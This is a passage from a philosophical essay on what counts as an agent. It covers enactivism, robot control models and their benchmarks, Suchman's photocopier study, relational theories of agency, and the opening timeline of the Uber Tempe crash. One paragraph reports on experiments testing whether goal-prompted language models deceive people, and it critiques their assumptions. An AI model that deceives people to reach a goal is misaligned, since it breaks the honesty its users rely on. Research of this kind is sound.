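Enactivists reply that norms can also arise at other levels. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a network of habits that sustain one another through use, with an identity that goes beyond biological survival. Someone who sees herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right, though her survival doesn't depend on it. The hunger striker likewise maintains an identity as a protester. This is a good reply, but it loses the simplicity of the bacterium example, because it is much less clear when an identity has failed than when a membrane has.

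Tomczyk argues that some groups also meet the conditions, because their members create and enforce the group's norms by talking to one another. John Mingers objects that a group doesn't produce its members, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had avoided this problem by treating communications as the parts of a social system instead of people, since one communication leads to another. But people still have to do the communicating, so a group could be an example of an agent that isn't alive as a whole, but not of an agent with no living parts.

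### A machine that had to maintain itself

Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly do not restrict their definition of agency to living organisms. It describes a form of organisation that regulates its exchange with the environment and thereby helps to sustain itself, which leaves open whether a machine could have it.

Barandiaran distinguishes two kinds of stability. A rock or a crystal stays as it is when nothing happens to it, whereas a flame or a cell lasts only while matter and energy keep flowing through it. A robotic vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when the battery runs low is more like the rock, so its docking isn't enough to count as self-maintenance. If it misses the dock, it can stand in a corner for a month and start again once someone charges it. A starving cell can't wait like that for long, because its parts are breaking down and only its own activity replaces them.

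A software agent that earned money and paid for its own server would be a harder case, because its existence would depend on what it did. If it failed to pay, the hosting company would delete it. An enactivist could object that the agent's files don't need constant rebuilding, since they would stay on a disk with the program switched off until somebody deleted them. This is a better objection than that other people built and run the server, because animals also rely on plants for oxygen, and Barandiaran and colleagues accept that every self-defining individual depends on a web of relations with others.

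A robot that continually rebuilt its own worn parts, and fell apart when it stopped, would have a much better claim to agency. Barandiaran notes that today's robots need people both to design them and to keep them going. Only their dependence on people for upkeep seems to rule out agency. If chemists built a protocell from scratch that then maintained itself, its laboratory origin would hardly disqualify it as an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of genuine digital agency, though they doubt that systems like today's language models could meet the strictest requirements. Tomczyk expects that an artificial agent, if anyone ever builds one, would function like an organism without being biologically alive.

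A functionalist can therefore accept all three conditions and deny that they require biology. If what matters is how processes depend on one another, any material that can support those processes should suffice. Varela himself proposed a notion of autonomy that would also cover non-biological systems.

The best enactive reply is that an agent could be made of different material but must really maintain itself. A simulated protocell makes no membrane, and the computer running it carries on whether the simulated cell lives or dies. Most current software fails this requirement. The requirement is still compatible with functionalism, since a functionalist can include energy and the replacement of parts among the causal roles that count. Many enactivists would resist this compromise because they think the physical details of a body matter in themselves. They may be right about perception, but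 the three conditions don't depend on this view.

### Is it a form of internalism?

Some philosophers of technology who favour relational theories class the enactive account as capacity-based, along with theories that require beliefs and intentions. By this they mean that it defines agency by what an entity has in itself, so an agent remains an agent whatever it is doing. On this reading, the enactive account would be a kind of internalism with stricter requirements.

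Barandiaran and colleagues say that all three conditions depend on the agent's inner organisation, and that behaviour alone is weaker evidence than a study of the mechanisms behind it. An internalist looking for plans inside a language model would agree with the second point.

The enactive account treats agency as something a system does, rather than something it simply has, like a shape. Laboratories keep *E. coli* in freezers for years and revive it by thawing it. A frozen cell still has its membrane, its receptors and the capacity to swim again, so it could still be an agent on a theory that considers only capacities. On the enactive account it isn't one while frozen, because it isn't maintaining itself or regulating any exchange with its surroundings. In the equations, too, the system alters the conditions of the interaction only for a limited period, and the same jump has a different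 result away from the cliff.

The enactive account also doesn't require an inner state that stands for an outcome. The chemical groups on the cell's receptors carry information about the last few seconds, but the cell needs no representation of the sugar it will reach. Enactivists and internalists are both interested in what goes on inside a system, but they disagree about what to look for there. Internalists could borrow the enactive way of drawing a system's boundaries for bacteria and cats, but not for Shakey, since only its engineers had reason to treat the vehicle and its computers as one system.

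## Robots controlled by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Engineers usually start with a network that can already answer questions about pictures, then train it on recordings of robots carrying out tasks. It learns to predict the recorded movements much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Unlike Herbert, a robot controlled by a VLA can follow instructions in English. It also has a body, which most language-model agents lack, so it is a good test of how much a body contributes to agency.

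### Putting the dishes in the sink

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, introduced a VLA called π0.5 in April 2025. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the model on robots with two arms, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down, in kitchens and bedrooms that did not appear in the training data. In one task, four dishes lie near a sink and the robot has to put them in it.

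1. A person gives the instruction "place the dishes in the sink".
2. The network receives the instruction along with images from four cameras, and writes a short subtask such as "pick up the cup".
3. A smaller set of weights in the same network, the "action expert", works out the movements. It uses the subtask, images from three of the cameras and the current positions of the joints. Starting from random numbers, it refines them in ten steps into 50 successive commands. Each command contains 18 or 19 values, including target positions for the arms and speeds for the wheels.
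4. The robot carries out the commands at a rate of 50 per second. Simple controllers compare each joint's position with its target and correct the difference. No other program plans a path or checks for collisions.
5. The cameras supply new images and the network computes more movements. Less often, it also writes a new subtask. Once the cup is in the gripper, this might be to put it in the sink.

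A single network runs both the slower process, which plans, and the faster one, which moves the robot. STRIPS plans a full sequence of actions, but this network outputs only the next step. That is enough for clearing dishes off a counter, because the robot can see which ones are left. It works less well when the scene doesn't show what the robot has already done. Black, Brown and colleagues report that the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

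An internalist will want to know whether the written subtask really guides the arm. The network's design makes this easier to establish than it is for a language model's written reasoning:

P(m, s | o, g) = P(m | o, s) × P(s | o, g)

- g is the person's instruction.
- o is what the cameras and joint sensors register.
- s is the subtask.
- m is the run of movements.

The first factor on the right doesn't contain g, so the instruction can affect the movements only through the subtask. In one experiment, the robot scored lower when a human expert chose the subtasks than when the network did. But the second-best version had seen examples of subtasks in training and wrote none itself, passing the instruction straight to the action expert. So the subtask guides the movements when there is one, but the robot can do much of the task without one.

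The scores need some care too. The robot gets one point for each dish it picks up and another for each dish it places in the sink, up to a maximum of eight. If it picks up all four and drops two on the floor, it scores 6 out of 8, or 75%. A web page with the same title, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), reports success rates of 83% with familiar kinds of object and 94% with unfamiliar kinds, again averaged over steps. (The unfamiliar objects only had to go into a drawer, while some of the familiar ones had to go into a sink, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

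*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model that adds something closer to an explicit goal. A second network generates images of how the scene should look shortly after the robot has made progress, and the action expert can use these images as well as the written subtask. For an internalist, the images are a very clear representation of an outcome.

### Half a second between pictures

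In action chunking, the network outputs a run of movements at once, and the robot carries out several of them before it uses new images. A full chunk from π0.5 lasts one second, since it contains 50 movements of 20 milliseconds (ms) each. The robot usually discards the later ones. In the standard arrangement that Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, used for comparison, it carries out 25 movements and then stops while the network computes the next chunk:

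25 × 20 ms = 500 ms

The robot moves for half a second without new visual input, and the images it uses are already slightly old when it starts. The network takes 76 ms to compute each chunk of movements. On the wheeled robot, resizing the images, sending them to another computer and similar tasks add about 42 ms, so the last movement in a chunk ends about 618 ms after the cameras took the images it depends on.

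The joint controllers keep working during this time, so the robot still has some feedback. They can correct an arm that has fallen short of its target, but they can't detect that a plate has slipped out of place.

Engineers accept this gap because chunks keep the movement consistent. Suppose an arm can pass either over or under an obstacle. A network that starts afresh at every step may switch between the two paths, which makes the arm jerk. Averaging the paths could send the arm straight into the obstacle. Looking before every movement is also impractical because the network would have to respond within 20 ms, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls practically unattainable.

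Black, Galliker and Levine's solution, real-time chunking, computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. On the wheeled robot, this computation takes 139 ms, during which the robot makes about seven movements. The program treats those movements as the fixed start of the new chunk, and the network fills in the rest so that it follows on smoothly. The old chunk's remaining movements also influence the new ones, but this influence weakens the further ahead they lie, so the new images can change the robot's course.

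The following times come from the published figures for the wheeled robot. The last column assumes each computation starts as soon as the previous one ends.

| | Stop and compute | Real-time chunking, as tested | Real-time chunking at its fastest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movements between pictures | 25 | 25 | 7 |
| Time standing still | 118 ms | 0 | 0 |
| Time between pictures | 618 ms | 500 ms | 140 ms |
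| Age of the pictures when the last movement based on them ends | 618 ms | 640 ms | 280 ms |

As tested, the method removed the pause but didn't let the robot act on fresher images. It could still lead to a tighter loop between seeing and acting, because it makes new chunks of actions fit together even when they are generated often. In simulated tasks of throwing, catching and balancing, it always did better when the robot acted for a shorter time between images.

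In 480 trials on real robots, Black, Galliker and Levine also compared how the methods performed with slower computation. An extra delay of 100 or 200 ms did not slow robots using real-time chunking, but robots that stopped to compute got steadily slower as the delay increased. With the added delay, averaging overlapping chunks made the arms shake badly enough to trigger the robots' protective stop.

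Some other designs shorten the gap by giving the fast process its own small network, which can respond sooner but do less. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) tries to train the network to continue smoothly, rather than having another program correct its output as the network runs.

### How tight must the loop be?

No robot with a digital computer, including Herbert, literally senses continuously, so an embodied theorist who rejected π0.5 on that ground would have to reject them all. People would also have trouble meeting that requirement, since they need about a tenth to a fifth of a second to correct a reach by sight.

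A better test is whether corrections arrive in time to matter. Dishes on a counter stay where they are, so a picture that is half a second old is still accurate. But a glass knocked off a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds, so a robot that takes pictures half a second apart could miss the whole fall. Its control loop is fast enough for clearing dishes but far too slow for catching them. Kinny and Georgeff found a similar trade-off in their simulated grid, where the best time to reconsider a plan depended on how fast the world changed.

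This makes embodied agency partly a matter of degree, and relative to a task. It also makes the disagreement with internalists less clear-cut, because a chunk is a short plan, a represented sequence of movements that the network computes before the robot makes any of them. An embodied theorist can reply that the robot soon replaces each chunk, and that over several minutes the movements stay on course mostly because of the dishes and the counter.

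High success rates don't show that these robots adjust their movements to what is happening around them. Black, Galliker and Levine point out that few objects move on their own in most simulated tests for such robots. A robot can get near-perfect scores in these tests while carrying out long sequences of movements between camera observations. Researchers have therefore begun to change the scene and check whether the robot still succeeds.

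### Moving the camera and the objects

Many of these experiments use LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that models score above 90% on the ordinary version largely by memorising fixed mappings from the training data, rather than by understanding the instructions or acting robustly. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests this by changing seven features of the tasks. According to *DIVA* (2026), LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants, and the official procedure doesn't allow training on them.

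The table gives the scores in *LIBERO-Plus* for OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, and OpenVLA-OFT, a 2025 version with better fine-tuning. The last column shows whether a robot would still succeed after each change if it were told its task and replayed a recorded movement with its cameras switched off, which helps show what the change can reveal.

| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | Would blind replay succeed? |
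| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera position, angle or field of view | 0.8% | 56.4% | Yes |
| The arm's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% | Probably not |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | Yes |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | Yes |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | Yes |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% | Only if the target stays put |
| All variants | 15.6% | 69.6% | |

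A score on the changed scenes means little without the score on the original ones, so *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a later benchmark, compares each system with its own performance under normal conditions. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) makes the same comparison for camera changes, using systems trained in several ways.

| Training | Usual camera | Changed camera |
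| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Images from many cameras | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Pairs of images of the same moment from different cameras | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| The same pairs, with an added requirement that both images lead to the same movements | 94.2% | 87.2% |

The drop from 91.1% to 16.8% when the camera is moved shows that the images influence the robot's movements, which rules out the simplest kind of replay. Moving the camera leaves every object where it was, so it couldn't affect a robot that ignored its cameras. The robot does worse because the network learned how to move only from pictures taken from one viewpoint.

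*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) explains why this is so fragile. Many networks express movements in coordinates fixed to the room, so the same approach to the same cup can require quite different numbers when the arm starts elsewhere. Expressing movements relative to what the robot currently observes removes part of this variation. Herbert avoided the problem altogether because the sensors that guided its grasp were on its hand.

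People also depend on a familiar viewpoint. Those who put on prism glasses, which shift everything they see to one side, miss when they first reach for things. They adapt with practice, whereas the robots in these tests kept the same weights throughout. The failures show that the robots' skills are rigid, but not that the robots are insensitive to their surroundings.

Results have improved since 2025, though unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its model succeeds in 96.2% of *LIBERO-Plus* variants with a changed starting position, but in only 60.9% with a changed camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. (It also claims 87.8% overall, about two points more than π0.5. That total is hard to reconcile with its separate scores, which would average at most 84% even if the model never failed because of image noise.)

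Rewording an instruction is a weak test of whether the robot uses it, because a robot could ignore the sentence and still succeed if the scene suggests only one obvious task. Black, Brown and colleagues used a better test, in which the robot had to move the one object out of five that the instruction named. They placed that object farthest away, so a robot that couldn't interpret the sentence would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.5 followed the instruction in 86% of cases with familiar kinds of object and 94% with unfamiliar ones.

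These scores don't show whether the robot recognises the scene and then carries out a learned movement, or corrects its movement as it goes. To find out, experimenters would have to move the cup after the arm has started reaching for it. Physical Intelligence shows videos of people interfering with the robot and says it reacts to them, but videos can't show how often it succeeds. Black, Galliker and Levine observed that π0.5 generally tries again after a failed attempt. The robot probably does some of both, recognising a familiar situation and then correcting its movement every half second or so.

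### What the body adds

Chai and Railton describe embodied agency as direct interaction with the environment through something like a body. They contrast it with smart glasses that track the wearer's progress on a task and display advice on what to do next. If the glasses displayed "pick up the cup", the wearer would decide whether to do it, and picking up the cup would be her action. When π0.5 outputs the same words, the arm moves without anyone deciding in between. The body therefore gives the network what Dung calls efficacy. It also provides a sensorimotor loop, since driving towards the sink changes what the cameras register next.

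People still provide most other things. They choose the task, give the demonstrations, and charge and repair the robot. Even the computation happens outside the robot's body, as Shakey's did. In the experiments on real-time chunking, the network ran on a workstation elsewhere in the building.

Chai and Railton's graded account counts even a robotic vacuum cleaner as a limited agent, so on their account this doesn't prevent the robot from being one. π0.5 does much more than the vacuum cleaner, because it chooses subtasks and adjusts its movements to the objects in front of it. Calling it an agent also distinguishes the robot putting a cup in the sink from the cup falling in because someone bumped the arm.

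An enactive theorist will answer that the robot has a body but doesn't maintain it. The robot partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry, and meets it better than a language model does, because it can move its cameras and rearrange its surroundings. But it lacks individuality and normativity. For example, if it breaks a plate, the household loses something, but the robot's motors and network keep running as before.

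The network that controls a robot isn't tied to a particular body. The Decoder's *Physical intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a type of robot for which its developer had no folding data. A bacterium can't move its metabolism into another cell in this way. Even if the agent is the whole robot rather than the network, it still doesn't maintain itself.

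Butlin's account raises a separate problem because it requires a system to learn from the consequences of its outputs. π0.5 learned by imitating demonstrations. Its training measured how closely it matched the recorded movements, not whether its own movements would have got a cup into a sink. π0.7 is a less clear case because its training data include failures and the behaviour of robots trained by reward, labelled for speed, quality and mistakes. But it still learns to predict recorded movements.

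The embodied and enactive accounts reach different verdicts because they explain different things. An explanation of why the gripper closes where it does has to mention the cup's position and the loop that connects the cup to the arm, but the robot's lack of self-maintenance is irrelevant. This favours the view that the loop is enough for a limited kind of agency. The enactive account better explains why the robot leaves the dishes on the counter until somebody asks it to move them.

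## The photocopier study: action produced between people and a machine

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed first-time users of an experimental photocopier at Xerox in the early 1980s. The copier had a harder job than a robot running π0.5, which is given its task in a sentence, because it had to infer from a few sensors what its users were doing. *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman's 1985 report that became a book in 1987, compares what the sensors registered with what the users thought was happening. The study matters to relational theories of agency because the users and the copier could each act correctly, given what they could detect, and their interaction could still fail.

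### A copier that inferred a plan

Xerox had heard complaints that one of its copiers was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. Suchman spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users and saw that they were confused. She couldn't tell what had gone wrong either, so she decided she needed video.

Researchers at the company also built a help system for the copier. Fikes (1983), in *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System*, describes what is very probably the same one, and says that it drew on studies of inexperienced users by Suchman and a colleague. (This is Richard Fikes, who had written STRIPS with Nilsson.)

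The help system first asked the user to describe the original and the copies she wanted. It used her answers to select a plan, and from then on it assumed that she was carrying out that plan. It displayed a few instructions at a time. The last instruction in each set was an action that a sensor could detect, such as closing a cover, and completing it brought up the next set.

Like PLANEX, which ran Shakey's plans, the program checked its plan from the last step backwards, so it could skip work that somebody had already done. One pair of users discovered that their original was larger than standard paper and started again with the reduction setting. Their document was still on the glass with the cover closed. The program had no record of their first attempt and couldn't detect whether a document was on the glass, but the closed cover was enough for it to skip to the instruction to press Start.

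Suchman encouraged people to come in pairs. Two people running a copier together have to tell each other what they think is happening, so the tapes captured their reasoning without an interviewer's questions. Her transcripts had four columns: what the users said and did that the machine couldn't detect, what they did that it could detect, what the machine did in response, and the designers' reason for that response. Only the two middle columns were available to both the users and the machine.

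### The wrong cover

One pair, Jean and a partner, wanted two-sided copies of a bound journal. The copier could make these only from loose pages, so they first had to copy the journal page by page, using a large section of the machine called the Bound Document Aid. They had to lift the aid, put the journal on the glass underneath, and slide a smaller document cover over it. This is a condensed version of what happened, in Suchman's four columns.

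| What the sensors missed | What they registered | What the screen showed | The design's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pair read that they should slide the document cover to the left. They decide that this means the whole aid, though Jean points out that "it said left" | | Place the original and close the document cover | The aid is open |
| | They push the aid shut | Open the aid | Nobody can copy a bound document with the aid shut |
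| Jean takes the new display to mean that they have done the last step. Her partner admits to having "just banged it down" | | No change | The program is waiting |
| They reread the instructions, find that they have already followed them, and decide to do it all again | They open the aid | Place the original and close the document cover | The aid is open |
| They look at the glass again, and Jean notices the smaller cover | They slide the cover shut | Press Start | Everything is ready for printing |

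When the pair shut the aid, the program treated the job as having returned to an earlier step, while Jean took the change of display as progress. Suchman attributes Jean's mistake to the habits of conversation. When someone follows an instruction and is then given a new one, this normally means they carried out the first correctly. A human instructor who saw a mistake would point it out or reword the instruction.

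Users brought the same habits to the copier. They took silence to mean that they hadn't finished, which was usually right. They took a repeated instruction to mean either that they should do the step again for the next page or that they had done it badly. With this program, a repeat could also mean that their last action had cancelled an earlier one. That doesn't happen in conversation, and the users didn't recognise it. Another pair in the same loop first decided that the copier should carry on by itself. When nothing happened, they wondered whether the journal was lying wrongly on the glass, which the copier couldn't detect.

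Jean and her partner got stuck again later. They now had their loose pages but had not changed the job description, so the screen showed instructions for copying a bound document. "Maybe it'll think we're done," Jean said, and she lifted the aid and put it down again. This failed only because she had moved the wrong part. Opening and closing the smaller cover would have worked. They eventually changed their answer about whether the original was bound.

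In another session, neither the users nor the machine detected a problem. The users wanted four copies of a multi-page document, but they loaded only the first page, as they would have on an older copier. The machine made four copies of that page. One of them asked, "So it made four of the first?" and looked at the screen, which showed that the copies were ready. She took pressing Start to mean copying page one, but in the program's plan it meant copying the whole document. The sensors couldn't detect which of the two was happening.

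### Maps and canoes

Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action and don't determine it. She compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it, but the traveller still has to work out which hill is the one on the map. In the same way, "slide the document cover left" was a sensible instruction, but Jean couldn't tell from it which piece of plastic was the document cover, and she found out by closing the wrong one. Bratman also thought that people's plans are incomplete, but he expected further reasoning about means to fill them in. Suchman argues that however long an instruction is, someone still has to match it to the things in front of her.

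The 1987 book made this point provocatively, claiming that someone canoeing through rapids may plan a route beforehand but effectively abandons the plan in the water and relies on her skills.

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, found this bizarre. Herbert Simon had helped to write the General Problem Solver, and he and Alonso Vera were defending the view that intelligent systems work by storing and transforming symbols. They replied that a canoeist who expects to abandon her plan shouldn't be on the river, and that a good plan for rapids includes ways to recover when the current pushes the canoe off course. More generally, they argued that a plan doesn't have to be a fixed sequence of actions. It can be a strategy for choosing each action using current information, and a symbolic program can store such a strategy.

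Vera and Simon gave a similar answer to the claim that skilled action bypasses representation. An experienced driver follows a bend without thinking about the steering wheel, but something in her must still classify the scene as a bend to the left and set off the movements that turn the car left. Vera and Simon represent this as a rule with a condition and an action, which the driver could be applying without being aware of it.

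Suchman (1993) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. Her study already contained material for an answer, because the help system was a strategy of the kind Vera and Simon describe. It chose every display from the current state of the machine rather than running through a fixed list. It failed because its information about that state was limited to the positions of a few parts, so it could not respond to a remark about the word "left".

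Vera and Simon could say that this only calls for a better program. After watching the tapes, a designer could add a rule that anyone who shuts the aid when told to shut the cover has probably confused the two. That would fix this loop, but the designer would have to foresee the next one. A language model with a microphone would need fewer such rules, since it could use what Jean said. This would support Vera and Simon's confidence that a machine can cope with such situations, though not their view about symbols. But the model would cope because it had access to more of the exchange, as one would expect from Suchman's columns.

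So the two sides were partly answering different questions. Vera and Simon were right that a plan can guide a canoe all the way down a river. But it doesn't follow that an observer who knows the plan knows what the canoeist is doing at a given moment, and the copier's designers had assumed something very like that. Other critics thought Vera and Simon had missed part of the case against them. In *Situated Action*, a reply with the same main title as their paper, Clancey (1993) denied that processes in the brain are similar in kind to the symbols people write down. *Situated cognition* accepts that Vera and Simon rebutted many of their opponents' claims but argues that they overlooked an important reading of the arguments.

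### Whatever makes a difference

Suchman's original study is about how people make sense of one another's actions, and she was careful not to ascribe intentions to the copier. Meanwhile, others were developing theories that extend agency to things. The French sociologist Bruno Latour complained that if only intentional, meaningful behaviour counts as action, it is hard to see how a hammer, a door closer or a list could act. His actor-network theory instead defines an actor as anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs, so whether something acts becomes a matter of observation. Without the switch under the document cover, Jean's session would have gone differently, so the switch counts as an actor.

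The American physicist and philosopher Karen Barad defines agency as intervening in the world's becoming. For Barad, relations come before the things they relate, so no person or machine exists fully formed, with its own agency, before entering a relation. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek makes the less sweeping claim that technologies help shape what people perceive and decide, as an ultrasound scan does for a doctor. He concludes that agency is always a product of the association between people and technologies, never purely human or purely technological. Both would say that the pair and the copier made the copies together, and that dividing the agency between them would be a mistake.

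In *Human–Machine Reconfigurations*, the expanded second edition of her book, Suchman moved from asking whether humans and machines are the same or different to asking when people treat the difference as relevant, how they draw it, and what follows. In a 2016 essay on autonomous weapons, she and Jutta Weber denied that autonomy is something a weapon has in itself. They also insisted on spelling out how humans and machines differ, which Latour's definition gives no reason to do.

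### Agency as impact

If agency belongs only to combinations, it is hard to say where a combination stops. When a soldier watches a radar screen for missiles, the agent would seem to be the soldier together with the radar. But they are part of a unit with a commander and an anti-missile system, the unit is part of an army, and the army has allies. If agency always belongs to the whole, nothing smaller than the alliance is an agent.

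An account called "agency as impact" avoids this by attributing agency at several levels at once. The radar is an agent because it affects what the soldier believes. The soldier and the radar together are an agent because they affect the commander. The unit is an agent because it affects the rest of the army. Each has agency, but only through its relations to others.

To limit the number of agents, the account counts an impact only if it plays a role in the lives of the people attributing agency. An asteroid that hits a planet in another galaxy is therefore not an agent. An ultrasound scanner loses its agency when a doctor ignores its image and regains it when a second doctor bases her diagnosis on the same image, even though the scanner did the same thing both times.

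The account lists six channels through which something can have an impact. All of them apply to the copier.

| Channel | Example from the copier sessions |
| --- | --- |
| Goal setting | Jean and her partner ask for two-sided copies |
| Sensation | Switches register which parts of the copier are open |
| Evaluation | The program compares the switches with the plan; the pair decide what a display means |
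| Action | The pair close a cover; the machine prints |
| Design | Engineers choose the sensors and the wording of the displays |
| Regulation | Copyright law may limit what people can copy from a journal |

More impact means more agency, and the channels can differ in importance. Whoever sets the goal traditionally has the most agency. But according to this account, a commander who simply approves every target an AI system identifies has less agency than the system, although the commander formally makes the final decision.

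This view helps identify who or what is shaping a decision, but it explains the capacity to act less well. Its defender considers an alien hermit whom no human will ever encounter and concludes that the hermit isn't an agent, whatever its abilities. But if the hermit builds a hut, it seems strange to say that the hut has no builder until an astronaut finds it. Likewise, a technician whose advice the company ignores has less influence than one whose advice it follows, but both gave advice. The account is explicitly meant for explaining and governing technology, and influence may be what matters for that purpose.

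### Reading the definitions

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), reject the idea that agency comes in amounts. To study how AI researchers write about agency, they searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "AI agent" and "language agent", read the most cited results, and followed citations backwards to find where definitions came from and forwards to see who had adopted them. They picked out a few definitions as typical, including six from the 1990s that they compared in a table.

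The standard of comparison comes from the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, compose it for some purpose, and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent, and that it has rights and duties to act in certain ways. All six definitions, including Russell and Norvig's, mentioned control and composition. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's mentioned anticipation or any element of accountability, and only his didn't treat agency purely as a property of an individual.

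Timaite and Castelle chose the six definitions as examples, so the count can't be used to judge how common such definitions are. But some influential definitions leave out accountability altogether, and a definition that does so can be broad enough to include a thermostat.

Timaite and Castelle conclude that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular situations, not something a model has more or less of. They cite evidence that such judgments vary. In one experiment, some participants treated ChatGPT as an agent and others didn't. In Samoan, the subject of "the boy threw the rock" can take a marker that the subject of "the boy fell" doesn't, so an anthropologist can study whom speakers present as the one who did it.

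Timaite and Castelle apply this to research on whether language models deceive people. Some experimenters tell a model in the prompt that it wants to achieve a certain goal, then study whether it deceives someone to achieve it. In their view, these experimenters have already treated the model as something with obligations and an awareness of others, so they find an agent because they assumed one. This criticism is fair for experiments that supply the goal, but weaker if a model deceives someone when nobody has suggested a goal that calls for deception.

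### Cause, constitution and attribution

Relational theorists make at least three claims, and each needs different support. The causal claim is that relations help cause agency. The constitutive claim is that relations are part of what agency is. The attributive claim is that being an agent is nothing more than being treated as one.

Suchman's tapes are excellent evidence for the causal claim, though internalists accept that claim too. Jean's next action depended on what the screen showed, which in turn depended on what she had just done.

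The constitutive claim is plausible for many particular actions. Pressing Start was an order for four copies only because of how the engineers had connected the button, just as printing "approved" grants a loan only inside a bank. The claim is much less plausible for the capacity to act. If someone had removed the copier, Jean would have lost the ability to make copies, but she could still have walked out of the room. Barad would answer that Jean herself exists only through relations. The copier study can't support that, because Jean and the machine both existed before they met. Jean also seems to have discovered which part was the document cover. If the exchange had determined which part was the cover, her first guess would have been as correct as her second.

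The attributive claim goes furthest, and it creates a problem for Timaite and Castelle's own warning that companies may call their models agents so that the public blames the models when something goes wrong. If being an agent is just being treated as one, a company that persuades everybody has made its claim true. Timaite and Castelle can still object that the result would be unjust, but to say that the company is mistaken, they need some fact about the model that the public could get wrong. They do appeal to such facts when they point out that present models don't go on learning from blame, and that a model's explanation of its earlier output may have little to do with how it produced that output.

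### The lid that falls shut

Many philosophers object to Latour that his definition makes everything an actor. He could reply that the definition is only advice on method. A sociologist who assumes in advance that door closers do nothing will miss how they change the way people use a building. This is good advice, but the definition gives up a distinction that the word "agency" was supposed to mark. If the Bound Document Aid had fallen shut under its own weight, the switch would have registered the same thing as when Jean's partner pushed it shut, and the same display would have come up. Latour's definition doesn't separate the two events, because they make the same difference, even though only the push is something a person did.

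Treating agency as impact has a milder version of the problem. Distant asteroids don't count as agents, but a die does when somebody rolls it to decide what to wear.

In 1994 the sociologist Monica Casper raised the political worry that giving agency to things can draw attention away from the people who have power over them. If agency belongs only to the pair and the copier together, it is unclear whom to ask for an explanation when the copies are wrong. Legal liability mostly requires identifying particular people or companies, so an agent with no separable parts is of little use in law.

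The copier study made designers more accountable by tracing users' trouble through the whole exchange with the machine. Designers often complained that users ignored instructions, which put the blame on the users. Suchman argued that people skip instructions when they believe they already know what to do, and her columns showed where the displays had confirmed a user's mistake. So relational analysis needn't blur accountability, as long as it lets an investigator identify the people within the arrangement. Agency as impact does this by treating design as a separate channel, while a theory on which only the whole arrangement can act makes those people harder to identify.

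The attributive claim has more trouble with the objection that convention can't settle what a system is. Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students put personal problems to a student counsellor in another room. They could ask only yes-or-no questions, and the counsellor answered at random. The students took the answers as advice, and when one contradicted an earlier one, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose. They were wrong to treat the answers as the work of somebody thinking about their problems, since the answers would have been the same whatever they had asked.

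If every student at the university had believed in the counsellor, the answers would have become influential, and the university could even have made them binding, but they still wouldn't have depended on the questions. Some facts about agency do depend on what other people accept, such as whether someone can sign for a company or give a referee's decision. Courts decide similar questions when they choose whose act a machine's output was. A bank can likewise agree to count whatever its program prints as a decision on a loan, but this doesn't make the program take the applicant's income into account.

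## The Tempe crash and the Air Canada chatbot: who acted

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Software was driving, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. Investigators had to find out what had gone wrong, and prosecutors had to decide whom to charge, even if philosophers can leave open whether Vasquez or the software acted. A Canadian tribunal later faced a similar, lower-stakes problem when Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer.

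### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents and doesn't assign legal fault. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the software's records with video from a camera facing Vasquez. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph.

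| Seconds before impact | What the software classified Herzberg as | Predicted path and response | Vasquez |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Not yet detected | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No path predicted | Looking down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Staying still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Staying still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Driving along the next lane | Looking down |
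| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Alternately driving along the next lane and staying still | Looking down |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Staying still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Riding along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds off braking for one second | Looks up about now |
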